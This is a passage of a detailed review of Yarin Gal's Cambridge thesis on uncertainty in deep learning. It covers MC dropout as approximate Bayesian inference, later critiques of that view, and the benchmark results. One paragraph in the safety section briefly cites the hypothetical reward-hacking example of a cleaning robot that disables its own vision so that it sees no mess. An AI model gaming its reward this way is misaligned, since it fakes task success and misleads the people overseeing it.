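# Yarin Gal's PhD thesis "Uncertainty in Deep Learning" (Cambridge, 2016)

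## What the thesis is and why it wanted networks to report uncertainty

Yarin Gal's *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, dated September 2016, is a PhD thesis in machine learning from the Department of Engineering at the University of Cambridge, supervised by Zoubin Ghahramani. It is about neural networks, the layered statistical models behind modern image recognition and language processing. Most of them output a prediction with no measure of how far to trust it. Gal starts from dropout, a common training technique that sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero to reduce overfitting (fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new data suffers). He argues that training with dropout already amounts to an approximate form of Bayesian statistics. If so, anyone can estimate the uncertainty of a network trained this way by running it several times on the same input with dropout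 left on and measuring the spread of the outputs.

Gal put the thesis online with a blog post on 13 October 2016 and updated the post on 4 June 2017. The current text of the thesis cites an accident report from January 2017, so it must have been revised after its first release. Much of it reworks papers that Gal wrote in 2015 and 2016, most of them with Ghahramani. According to the blog post, the new material includes a discussion of AI safety, a historical survey of Bayesian neural networks, an analysis of the estimators used to train them, comparisons of dropout with rival techniques, an application to choosing which images to label, and a procedure for tuning the dropout probabilities. Gal modelled the writing on the thesis of the Cambridge professor David MacKay and thought the result looked like a 120-page blog post.

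### A dog classifier and a cat

In the opening chapter, *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, Gal imagines a website that identifies a dog's breed from a photograph, using a network trained on labelled pictures of dogs. A user then uploads a picture of a cat. The network can output only dog breeds, so it returns one of them, perhaps with a high score. The cat is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data. Gal wants the network to still make a prediction, but with a warning that the input lies outside its training data.

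He makes the same point with measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa. Far beyond the last measurement, a standard network and a probabilistic model both predict unreasonable values, but the probabilistic model's prediction has a wide error band.

A standard network has no such band because training gives it a point estimate, which is a single value for each weight (an adjustable number inside the network), and so a single function from inputs to outputs. Other weights might fit the dog pictures equally well but disagree about the cat. Gal calls doubt about which model fits the data epistemic or model uncertainty, and this includes doubt about the model's structure as well as its weights. More data can reduce this uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as imprecise measurements. Some writers call it irreducible, but Gal avoids the word because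 a better instrument would reduce it. Predictive uncertainty combines the two.

### Why a high softmax output is not confidence

Classifiers do already print probabilities. They come from the softmax function, which turns the raw scores f₁, …, f_D for D classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_d = exp(f_d) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

Gal argues that people often mistake softmax outputs for the model's confidence. He illustrates this with a sketch of a problem with one input variable and two classes. The training data lie in a narrow interval and constrain the fitted function there. Outside the interval, the function continues its trend, so at a distant point x* the score is very large and the softmax output for class 1 is 1, even though there are no observations near x* to support it.

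The near-certainty came from considering only one of the functions that fit the data. These functions diverge outside the training interval. If half of them give a score of +6 at x* and half give −6, the scores become probabilities of about 0.998 and 0.002, which average to 0.5.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved something close to this for networks that use the popular ReLU activation, max(0, x). A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant within each. When almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in one region. The gaps between the class scores then grow in proportion to α, and the softmax output for one class tends to 1. The theorem requires an unbounded input space, so it does not directly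 cover images, whose pixel values are bounded.

Softmax does better on images than the sketch suggests. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) quote Gal's complaint and compare it with benchmark results. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. Plain softmax confidence achieves between 75% and 99%, depending on the dataset and the network, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1% to 5%.

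Their explanation is that the later layers of a deep network respond to whatever separates the training classes. An unfamiliar image seldom contains those features at the usual strength and in the usual combinations, so it tends to land near a boundary between classes, where softmax confidence is low. A sketch with one input variable omits this effect of the later layers. When softmax confidence did fail, it was more because the network represented unfamiliar images much like familiar ones than because of runaway extrapolation. Gal was right that the softmax doesn't guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but his account poorly describes how image classifiers usually behave, and any replacement has to improve on softmax confidence, which is already a fairly strong baseline.

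### The safety argument

Gal wanted uncertainty estimates mainly because people were beginning to hand these models decisions that could endanger lives. In his first example, a physician advises a patient based on an expert's reading of a medical record and considers how confident the expert is. If the expert uses an automated cancer detector and a scan contains structures absent from the detector's training data, the detector may make an unreasonable suggestion and bias even a skilled expert. With an uncertainty estimate, the expert could see when the suggestion is little better than a random guess.

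On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Gal blames a low-level component that failed to distinguish the white side of the trailer from a bright sky. He suggests that the car could have alerted the driver to take over if the vision system had output its uncertainty.

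The bright-sky explanation came from Tesla, as DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reports, and according to the company statement quoted by Traffic Technology Today, the driver missed the trailer too. The explanation does not appear in the document Gal cites, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's investigators pointed to the system's design. The camera software classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, so the side of a trailer was not one of its targets. The radar looked for vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car, and automatic braking required the camera and radar to agree. This account arguably suits Gal's argument better, because the side of a trailer was outside what the camera software was built to classify, roughly as a cat is for the dog classifier.

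His remedy is less well supported. NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds, during which the car driver neither braked nor steered. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, federal accident investigators at the NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, which they traced to overreliance on the automation. An alert might have roused the car driver, but it would have had to come early, and an industry test project that NHTSA quotes had found that braking systems usually recognised a crossing vehicle very late or not at all.

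Gal's last case covers critical systems such as nuclear plant controls and high-frequency trading, where computers place orders too fast for anyone to follow and one unusual command could cause a calamity. Developers of rule-based software can sometimes prove before release that a program behaves as intended, but Gal writes that this is not possible with machine learning systems. He proposes treating uncertain outputs as special cases. The system could pass the input to a human, or it could run a simple, fast model on everything and use a slower, more elaborate one only when the fast model is uncertain. Both options take time. Amodei, Olah and colleagues had noted a few months earlier, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), that asking a human may not be possible when a decision is urgent, and trading looks like a clear example.

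Gal cites the same paper to distinguish his own sense of "AI safety". He writes that most of the field concentrates on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and on problems such as reward hacking. In one example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision. Gal is concerned with supervised learning, where a model maps inputs to outputs and a wrong output can endanger someone. He slightly overstates the contrast. Reward hacking is one of five problems in the paper, and another is the difference between training data and the data encountered in use. One example of that problem, very close to Gal's own first case, is a wrong medical diagnosis made with such high confidence that nobody flags it for human inspection.

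All three of Gal's cases assume that the uncertainty estimate rises on the inputs that cause harm. If it stays low for the strange scan or the sideways trailer, nothing triggers the hand-over. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, showed that even exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee this rise. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, g and h, which disagree at every input, and g generates data over a limited range. Once the data have ruled out h, no epistemic uncertainty remains anywhere, even far from the observed inputs. They also analyzed very wide networks, for which exact Bayesian calculation is possible, and found that common designs produce uncertainty that does not track where the training data lie.

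Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that uncertainty about which label to assign differs from evidence that an input is of a new kind. A cat-dog classifier may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs, and they find that Bayesian methods do not fix this. The opposite error also matters, because ordinary but ambiguous inputs raise uncertainty too, and Gal's scheme would send each of them to a human.

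Other evidence supports Gal's assumption. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained classifiers on 5,000 or fewer images of either handwritten digits or small photographs, and found that Bayesian methods detected unfamiliar inputs better than their non-Bayesian counterparts. How well the assumption holds seems to vary with the model and the amount of data, so a safety case would need to include a test of it on the system in question.

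### Earlier Bayesian networks and the four requirements

Bayesian neural networks, which give the weights a probability distribution instead of single values, were decades old by 2016. The method begins with a prior p(ω), a distribution over the weights ω before any data come in. Given training inputs X and outputs Y, Bayes' theorem turns it into a posterior:

p(ω | X, Y) = p(Y | X, ω) p(ω) / p(Y | X)

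The prediction for a new input x* is then an average over all settings of the weights, each counted according to its posterior probability:

p(y* | x*, X, Y) = ∫ p(y* | x*, ω) p(ω | X, Y) dω

The obstacle is the denominator p(Y | X), an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which has no exact solution for a neural network. Variational inference sidesteps it. One picks a simpler family of distributions q_θ(ω) and adjusts θ to bring q_θ as close as possible to the posterior, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the measure of distance. That is equivalent to maximising

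∫ q_θ(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω − KL(q_θ(ω) || p(ω))

where the first term rewards explaining the data and the second penalises straying from the prior. A hard integral thus becomes an optimisation problem.

Gal traces the idea to researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s and explains what kept it from wide use. In 1992 MacKay ran an extensive study in which he approximated the posterior with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around one good setting of the weights. Neal later failed to reproduce some of the results, and Gal presumes the approximation was too crude. In 1993 Hinton and Van Camp produced what Gal regards as the first variational method, although they arrived at it through information theory. They gave each weight its own independent Gaussian, which discarded the correlations between weights, and demonstrated the technique only on networks with a single hidden layer.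 Barber and Bishop restored the correlations in 1998, but their method needed a table whose size grows with the square of the number of weights, so a million weights would require a trillion entries.

Neal's 1995 thesis instead drew samples from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses equations from the physics of motion and assumes nothing about the posterior's shape. Gal accepts that it gives good results, but each step needs a calculation over the entire dataset, and choosing the step size is "somewhat of an art".

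The first method Gal calls practical came from Graves in 2011, who worked with random subsets of the data and estimated the difficult integral by sampling. It could be scaled up but performed badly, perhaps because it again treated the weights as independent, and for years few researchers built on it. In 2015 Blundell and colleagues improved it enough to match existing approaches. Their version stores a mean and a variance for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters without making the network much more capable, and Gal thought this too demanding for large models.

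He also considered training several ordinary networks from different random starts and measuring how much their predictions differ. He objected that networks built from radial basis functions all predict zero far from the data, so their predictions would be identical there, when they should differ. The warning is fair, but it relies on one unusual kind of network. Hein and colleagues showed that ReLU networks keep extrapolating far from the data, so their predictions can still differ there.

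From these failures Gal drew four requirements for a practical technique:

1. It should scale well to large data.
2. It should adapt easily to complex models, including ones as big as the hardware allows.
3. It should leave existing model architectures and training objectives unchanged.
4. Non-experts should find it easy to use and understand.

Dropout already went some way toward meeting the third, because a great many networks were trained with it. All four concern how convenient a method is and how much computation it needs. None sets a standard for how accurate the uncertainty estimates must be, which Gal left to experiment.

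## The theory: dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference

Variational inference needs a family of distributions q_θ(ω) over the weights, and Gal's main step is to pick the family that dropout already produces. An earlier version of the idea, in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), presented dropout networks as approximations to deep Gaussian processes, which are layered probability distributions over functions. In the thesis, Gal works with the weights directly, which makes the argument shorter.

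### From dropped units to random weights

Take a network with one hidden layer. It multiplies the input x by a weight matrix M₁, adds an offset, applies a non-linear function to get the hidden units h, and multiplies h by a second matrix M₂ to get the output. Dropout multiplies h by a mask ε₂, a list of zeros and ones drawn afresh for each input, where each entry is zero with probability p. A hidden unit affects the output only through its own row of M₂, so zeroing the unit has the same effect as zeroing the row:

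(h ⊙ ε₂) M₂ = h (diag(ε₂) M₂)

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and diag(ε₂) is a matrix with the mask on its diagonal. Masking the inputs likewise zeroes rows of M₁. Each pass through a dropout network is therefore an ordinary pass through a network with randomly drawn weights. The weights are drawn from a distribution q_θ(ω), in which each row is zero with probability p and otherwise takes its trained value. The parameters θ are the trained values M₁ and M₂.

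Dropout training works on random batches of B examples out of N and minimises

(1/B) Σ ½‖yᵢ − f(xᵢ; ω̂ᵢ)‖² + λ‖M‖²

where ω̂ᵢ is the draw of weights for example i. The last term is weight decay, a penalty on large weights whose strength λ the user sets (Gal allows a different λ for each layer). Now suppose the data equal the network's output plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/τ, so that τ is the noise precision. The squared-error term then equals −(1/τ) log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, ω̂ᵢ) plus a constant. Multiplying the whole loss by Nτ, which does not move its minimum, gives

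−(N/B) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, ω̂ᵢ) + Nτλ‖M‖²

The variational objective, with its sign reversed and its integral estimated from one draw of weights per example, is

−(N/B) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, ω̂ᵢ) + KL(q_θ(ω) || p(ω))

The first terms match, so the two procedures follow the same gradients, up to scale, if the KL term has the same gradient as Nτλ‖M‖² with respect to the trained weights. Gal calls this the KL condition. The argument also applies to classification, with τ set to 1.

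### When the KL condition holds

That depends on the prior. Gal's usual choice gives each weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/l². He calls l the prior length-scale: a large l favours small weights and smooth functions, and a small l favours erratic ones. In Appendix A he derives

KL ≈ ((1−p) l² / 2) ‖M‖² + terms that do not involve M

To get there he replaces each of a row's two possible values with a very narrow Gaussian and assumes that the two Gaussians do not overlap, which becomes more accurate as the number of hidden units grows. He also gives a discrete prior, with the same bell-shaped weighting but only on a finite grid of values, such as the numbers a computer can store. For that prior the condition holds exactly. Setting the coefficient of ‖M‖² equal to Nτλ gives

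τ = (1−p) l² / (2Nλ)

So for a given length-scale and amount of data, choosing stronger weight decay means assuming noisier data.

Gal concludes that "a network already trained with dropout is a Bayesian NN", with all the properties of one. He extends this result to other ways of injecting noise, including Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by random numbers centred on 1. Kingma and colleagues worked out the Gaussian case in parallel in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015).

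### The mean and variance of MC dropout

To make a prediction, one runs the input x* through the network T times with dropout on. For a single output,

mean ≈ (1/T) Σ f(x*; ω̂ₜ)

variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ f(x*; ω̂ₜ)² − mean²

Suppose N = 1,000, p = 0.1, l = 1 and λ = 0.0001. Then τ = 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If four passes return 2.0, 2.4, 1.6 and 2.0, their mean is 2.0 and their variance is 0.08. Adding 1/τ ≈ 0.222 gives 0.302, a standard deviation of about 0.55. (Four passes keep the arithmetic short; the estimates improve with more.)

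Nearly three quarters of that variance is the noise term, which is the same for every input. Only the remaining 0.08 can rise when an input is unfamiliar. The noise term is also easy to get wrong, because the 2 in the formula for τ comes from the ½ in the squared error, which Gal notes many software packages leave out. With those packages, τ would be 9 and the standard deviation about 0.44.

Classification needs other summaries, because each pass returns a list of probabilities. In one of Gal's examples, a classifier of dogs and cats gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 on every pass. In another, half the passes give 1 and half give 0. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread, is the same too. Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the passes. It is zero in the first case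 and log 2 ≈ 0.69 in the second, where the sampled networks disagree, so it serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. (Gal prints 0.5 for the second value, which looks like a slip.)

The method requires T passes through the network instead of one. Gal says these can run in parallel, taking the same time as a single pass. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that devices with limited resources may not be able to run them in parallel.

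### Does the spread shrink as data grow?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, but Ian Osband has argued since 2016 that with MC dropout it need not. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer) gives a later version of the argument. As summarised by Foong, Burt and colleagues in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), it says that duplicating the data leaves the predictive distribution unchanged, and that in a linear model with a fixed dropout rate and weight decay, more data do not reduce the uncertainty.

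A network with one weight shows that MC dropout's uncertainty can fail to shrink as data grows. Suppose the data follow y = x without noise, with p = 0.5 and no weight decay (λ = 0), and call the trained weight m. Dropout zeroes the weight on half the passes, where the squared error is x² whatever m is. On the other half the error is (1−m)²x², which is smallest at m = 1. So training gives m = 1, and MC dropout predicts 0 or x with equal chance, however much data there is. An exact posterior would concentrate around a weight of 1 as data grows. Foong and colleagues point out that a fixed prior requires λ to shrink as N grows, but that doesn't solve the problem here because λ is already zero.

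One of Gal's replies is that the variance of the weights differs from the variance of the predictions. Even if the first layer's weights have a fixed distribution, the later layers can learn to transform it into any other distribution, so the predictive variance can still adapt. This is correct for deep networks, but it doesn't show that training finds such a solution, and it doesn't apply to the one-weight case, which has no later layers.

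Another is that p should be tuned. In the one-weight case, the expected squared error at m = 1 is px², so tuning would set p = 0 and remove the false spread. Gal proves more generally that in linear regression with inputs that vary, if p is optimised along with the weights, the best p tends to zero as N tends to infinity, and the approximate posterior collapses to a point. He advises trying a grid of values and keeping the one that gives held-out data the highest log probability, a score that penalises both overconfidence and excessive uncertainty.

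Users do not always tune for that score. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), a grid search over dropout rate and weight decay selected a dropout rate of 12.5% because it maximised accuracy. A rate chosen that way may still give poor uncertainty estimates. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016), which contains its own derivation of dropout as variational inference, warns that the uncertainty is effectively "fixed in advance" by the dropout rate.

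Near the end of the thesis, Gal shows how to learn p during training. For a layer with K inputs, the KL term adds −(K/N) H(p) to the loss, where H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p). This term favours p near 0.5 and has less influence as the amount of data grows. Ordinary gradient methods cannot adjust p through a mask of zeros and ones, so Gal replaces the mask with draws from the Concrete distribution, which take values between 0 and 1 but are mostly close to 0 or 1.

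He tested this on data from y = 2x + 8 with noise of standard deviation 1, using between 10 and 10,000 points and a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Epistemic uncertainty fell as the data grew, and the estimate of the noise improved. The input layer's learned dropout rate went to nearly zero at every dataset size. He describes the other layers' rates as close to 0.5 on the smallest dataset and between 0.1 and 0.2 on the largest. Gal, Hron and Kendall published the method separately in *Concrete Dropout* (2017) and reported better-calibrated uncertainty in large models without the compute-intensive grid search.

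The objection therefore succeeds against a fixed p but is much weaker against a learned one. Even with a learned p, though, the uncertainty can shrink too fast. In the one-weight model with ten observations at x = 1, a noise variance of 1 and a standard normal prior, minimising Gal's objective over both m and p gives p ≈ 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.09 for the weight, compared with 0.30 under the exact posterior. With 100 observations, the exact value is still 0.10, while the dropout value is practically zero. This happens because dropout can represent uncertainty about this weight only by sometimes setting it to zero, and a few observations make zero implausible. The effect is less extreme in wide networks, which have many units to drop, as Gal's own experiment shows.

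Gal also found that the variational objective was unreliable for choosing p. In a network with four hidden layers, it tracked performance on held-out data when he set τ to 20 or 50. At τ = 10, the objective was better with p = 0.5 than with no dropout, although dropout worsened the held-out score. With a thousand times more data, it tracked held-out performance again. One explanation he suggests is that p may be part of the model rather than the approximation, in which case changing p changes the model whose posterior is being approximated.

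### The undefined divergence

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) made a more technical criticism in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, where they examined whether the variational objective exists. Ghahramani had supervised the thesis, and Hron had contributed code to it.

The KL divergence from q to the prior is defined only if q gives zero probability to any set of values that has zero probability under the prior. Dropout breaks this rule because its q puts all its probability on two exact values for each row, and a Gaussian prior gives any exact value zero probability. Gal knew this, so he used narrow Gaussians in one derivation and a discrete prior in the other. He also admitted that the narrow Gaussians add a constant that goes to infinity as they narrow.

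Hron and colleagues found gaps in both repairs. The proof in Appendix A relies on the assumptions that the differences between possible rows follow a normal distribution and that the expected squared length of a row keeps growing with its dimension. Neither is certain, because training changes the rows, and standard initialisation is designed to keep this expected squared length roughly constant. The discrete version must be converted back to continuous weights before gradient methods can be used, and Gal does not give the details of that step. Choosing whichever version satisfies the KL condition would risk circular reasoning.

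They then proposed their own fix, the quasi-KL divergence. To derive it, they subtract from the KL divergence a quantity that does not depend on the trained weights, and let the Gaussians narrow or the grid become finer. Both limits equal the average of log(q/p) under q, where p here is the prior density. The quasi-KL divergence satisfies Gal's KL condition, so dropout training does follow the gradients of a well-defined objective. For ordinary dropout, the criticism therefore strengthens the central calculation.

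The interpretation is weaker, however, because the quasi-KL divergence can be negative and no longer gives a lower bound on the probability of the data. Such a bound normally justifies using a variational objective to choose the prior's settings. Hron and colleagues suggest that its absence may explain why dropout users have to find those settings by grid search. They leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence yields a sensible approximation to the posterior.

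Gaussian dropout fares worse because Kingma and colleagues used a prior with density proportional to 1/|w|, which puts infinite mass around zero. With standard networks, the posterior then has infinite total mass too, so it is not a probability distribution and inference has nothing to approximate. Hron and colleagues conclude that the method is better understood as ordinary fitting with a penalty, which may be why it still performs well.

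### Uncertainty that dropout cannot express

Even when the objective is valid, the set of candidate distributions may be poor. Foong and colleagues considered regression networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and dropout on that layer but not on the inputs. They proved that the predictive variance of these networks is a convex function of the input, so the variance at any point between two inputs cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those two inputs.

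The proof is short. With the first layer fixed, the output is a sum of hidden units multiplied by independent random weights, so its variance is

Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) · max(0, aᵢ(x))² + a constant

where each aᵢ is a linear function of x plus a constant. Squaring max(0, aᵢ) gives a curve that is flat and then bends upwards. Every such curve is convex, and so is their sum.

When data fall in two well-separated clusters, a good model should be confident at each cluster and less confident in the gap. Dropout in this network cannot produce this pattern, whatever the prior, dropout rate or optimiser. The limitation comes from the dropout approximation rather than the Bayesian model itself. When Foong and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same kind of network, uncertainty rose clearly in the gap, and exact inference in an infinitely wide version gave almost the same result.

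Deeper networks avoid this limitation in principle, which supports Gal's remark about later layers. With two sufficiently wide hidden layers and no dropout on the inputs, MC dropout can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous non-negative variance arbitrarily closely. In practice, training did not find these solutions. In networks 50 units wide, uncertainty between the clusters was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. For variational inference more generally, Foong and colleagues also started training from weights that already gave the right uncertainty in the gap, and optimisation removed it. They conclude that the objective is at least partly responsible for this failure.

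Applying dropout to the inputs makes the problem worse, because the variance then cannot be small at two points whose predicted means differ greatly, however deep the network is. Gal's derivation includes input dropout, but when he learned the dropout rates, those for the input layer fell nearly to zero, which suggests that input dropout scores poorly under the objective itself.

They also let each method choose which examples to label in a dataset about naval propulsion, starting from five examples and adding 50. With one hidden layer, MC dropout ended with a test error of 0.69, compared with 0.22 when the examples were chosen at random. With exact inference in the infinitely wide model, the error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random choice. Dropout failed more because of Osband's problem than because of the convexity theorem, since its uncertainty stayed high in clusters it had already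 sampled heavily. With three hidden layers, MC dropout did slightly better than random choice.

Gal had acknowledged a related weakness, that variational inference tends to underestimate variance, but he thought it mattered little in practice. The underestimation arises because the KL divergence heavily penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has none, but penalises it less for missing regions that the posterior covers. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reported better uncertainty estimates from replacing the KL divergence with alternatives. Changing the divergence changes which member of the family training selects, but the convexity theorem still applies because it covers every member.

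### Is the method Bayesian?

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that MC dropout is essentially not Bayesian. They fitted a model with ten weights to noisy data generated by a model of the same form. Dropout can produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the fitted model, one for each way of zeroing weights. None of these was the true model, so MC dropout assigned the true model zero probability. Gaussian approximations avoided this problem because they spread probability continuously.

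The test is harsher than it sounds, because any method that ends with a finite list of networks will almost surely miss the exact true weights, even though its predictions may still be good. Their point about where the 1,024 versions lie is more damaging. All of them come from one fitted set of weights with some entries set to zero, so dropout's approximate posterior always has many separate peaks, even when the true posterior has only one. This pattern of peaks comes from the design of dropout, although the fitted weights depend on the data.

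Le Folgoc and colleagues propose treating the on-off switches as part of the prior. Training then finds a single best value for the weights, and prediction averages over switches drawn from a prior that the data never updated. Gal had considered a similar idea in the thesis, where he derives an approximate posterior for a prior that sets some rows exactly to zero. This posterior closely resembles dropout, except that the data influence how likely each row is to be zero. He suggests that a grid search over the dropout rate partly imitates this influence.

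The choice between these readings affects what a user may infer from the derivation more than the derivation itself. Dropping units is exactly equivalent to making the weights random, and the quasi-KL limit justifies matching the gradients for ordinary dropout. But a dropout network lacks some properties of a Bayesian one, contrary to Gal's claim that it has them all. Its uncertainty need not shrink with more data when the dropout rate is fixed, and it can be as low between clusters of data as at the clusters themselves.

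## The experiments: how good the uncertainty estimates are

A dropout network gives a different answer on each pass, so users need a way to turn the answers into a measure of uncertainty. Gal uses their variance for regression and compares three measures for classification.

The variation ratio is the share of passes whose label differs from the most common one. Each pass's label is drawn from its softmax probabilities, and if the most common label comes up f times in T passes, the ratio is 1 − f/T. The other two measures are predictive entropy and mutual information, which is the part of that entropy that comes from disagreement between passes.

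With natural logarithms and many passes, the measures take these values for a classifier of dogs and cats:

| Probability of "dog" | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 on every pass | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 on half the passes, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Gal also gives 0.5 for the entropies, but that value is correct only for the variation ratio. Like the entropy, the variation ratio is the same whether every pass gives even odds or the passes contradict each other.

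Gal concedes that the uncertainty estimates are not calibrated, so the stated probabilities need not match how often the predictions come true. Their scale can also differ from one dataset to another. For regression, he suggests comparing the standard deviation for each new input with those for a validation set. A standard deviation of 5 is high if almost all validation points have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but low if most are between 10 and 15. This comparison ranks inputs by uncertainty, which is enough to choose which ones to send to a human but not to state the chance of an error.

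### Does mutual information measure what more data would remove?

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) sets out the usual definition, in which epistemic uncertainty is the reducible part of the total and aleatoric uncertainty is the irreducible part. Many researchers therefore read mutual information as the epistemic part and the average entropy of the passes as the aleatoric part. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that these quantities only estimate how much uncertainty more data would and would not remove, and that the estimates are sometimes very poor.

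For example, suppose a model treats every bias of a coin between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It gives heads a probability of 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 0.693. The average entropy over all the possible biases is 0.5, and the mutual information is the difference, 0.193. Enough tosses would reduce the predictive entropy to 0 if the coin has two heads, but would leave it at 0.693 if the coin is fair. The mutual information is the average reduction over the coins the model considers possible, and may be far off for the actual coin.

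Bickford Smith and colleagues found errors of this kind even in very simple models with exact Bayesian inference, although the errors shrank with more data. They trace some of the confusion to Gal's work. The thesis stated that total uncertainty is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and measured the epistemic part by variance, while a 2017 paper by Gal and others used mutual information. Bickford Smith and colleagues would instead choose the measure to suit the decision at hand, so a user penalised for squared error would use variance and one scored on log probability would use entropy.

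Mutual information still worked better than predictive entropy for choosing which examples to label, even where it was the worse estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They suggest this is because it better tracks how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next observation, which matters more when labels arrive a few at a time. The criticism therefore doesn't rule out using mutual information to choose examples, but it undercuts the inference that low mutual information means more data would not help. The definitions are still disputed, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the usual one in its title.

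### Error bands on small problems

Readers can judge Gal's first tests by eye. He trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units each on about 200 carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa, then had them extrapolate. With ReLU units, MC dropout's error band widened away from the data, as did the band from a Gaussian process, the probabilistic model he used for comparison. With TanH units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, the band stayed bounded. Gal drew this band at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

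Gal found the same contrast on 5,000 noisy synthetic points, where he also tried Gaussian dropout and two more traditional variational approximations. With all four methods, uncertainty grew far from the data for ReLU networks but not for TanH or sigmoid ones. This growth depends heavily on the activation function because a ReLU network continues its slope outside the data, so small differences between passes grow with distance, whereas TanH units level off. Someone who changed the activation function for other reasons might not notice that uncertainty no longer grew far from the data.

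The uncertainty estimates were worse for interpolation. Gal removed segments from a record of solar irradiance and used a Gaussian process and a five-layer dropout network to fill them in. Both predicted the missing values well and gave higher uncertainty in the gaps, but the dropout network's uncertainty was considerably too small. Gal writes that the experiment demonstrates the dangers of uncertainty estimates from variational methods, which is hard to reconcile with his remark elsewhere in the thesis that underestimation is not a real concern in practice. Foong and colleagues later found that trained deep networks showed the same overconfidence between clusters of data.

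Gal's one classification test of this kind used LeNet, a small image network, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits with dropout before the last layer. He showed it 12 images of a 1, each rotated further than the last, and ran 100 passes on each. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the remaining five 7. On the images it labelled 5, the softmax output varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1 between passes. Gal argues that a system should ask a person for a label in such cases. The example shows that the spread between passes can reveal a doubtful prediction, but one rotated digit isn't enough to show how often it does.

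### Ten regression datasets

To compare methods numerically, Gal reused a test that Hernández-Lobato and Adams had designed for probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), another approximate Bayesian method. The test uses ten regression datasets, on subjects ranging from house prices to concrete strength. The main score is the average log-likelihood, which is the average log of the probability density that the model assigns to the true held-out values, and higher is better.

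MC dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets. On Boston Housing it scored −2.46, against −2.57 for PBP and −2.90 for Graves's variational method. The 0.11 lead over PBP means MC dropout assigned the true prices about 12% more probability density on (geometric) average. MC dropout also had the lowest prediction error, or tied for it, on every dataset except Yacht Hydrodynamics, where PBP did better.

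It is less clear how much of this came from the uncertainty estimates, because more accurate predictions also raise the log-likelihood. When Gal set the dropout probability to zero on Boston Housing, the log-likelihood fell to −2.59 and the root mean square error rose from 2.97 to 3.07, so dropout clearly helped, but partly by improving the predictions. Even without dropout, the network nearly matched PBP, although its error band has the same width for every input.

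The networks were also tiny, with one hidden layer of 50 units on most datasets and dropout probabilities of 0.05 or 0.005. Gal warns that larger models might give different results. He reports that Bui and colleagues (2016) extended the comparison to many more methods, and that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did best on average but took much longer to run. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that needs less computation, did better than dropout on five datasets and worse on the other five.

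Bui and colleagues used the error margins first published for dropout, which Gal later found were 4.5 times too large. He had probably reported standard deviations as standard errors, since most of the results averaged 20 random splits of the data and the square root of 20 is about 4.5.

### Gains in accuracy are a separate matter

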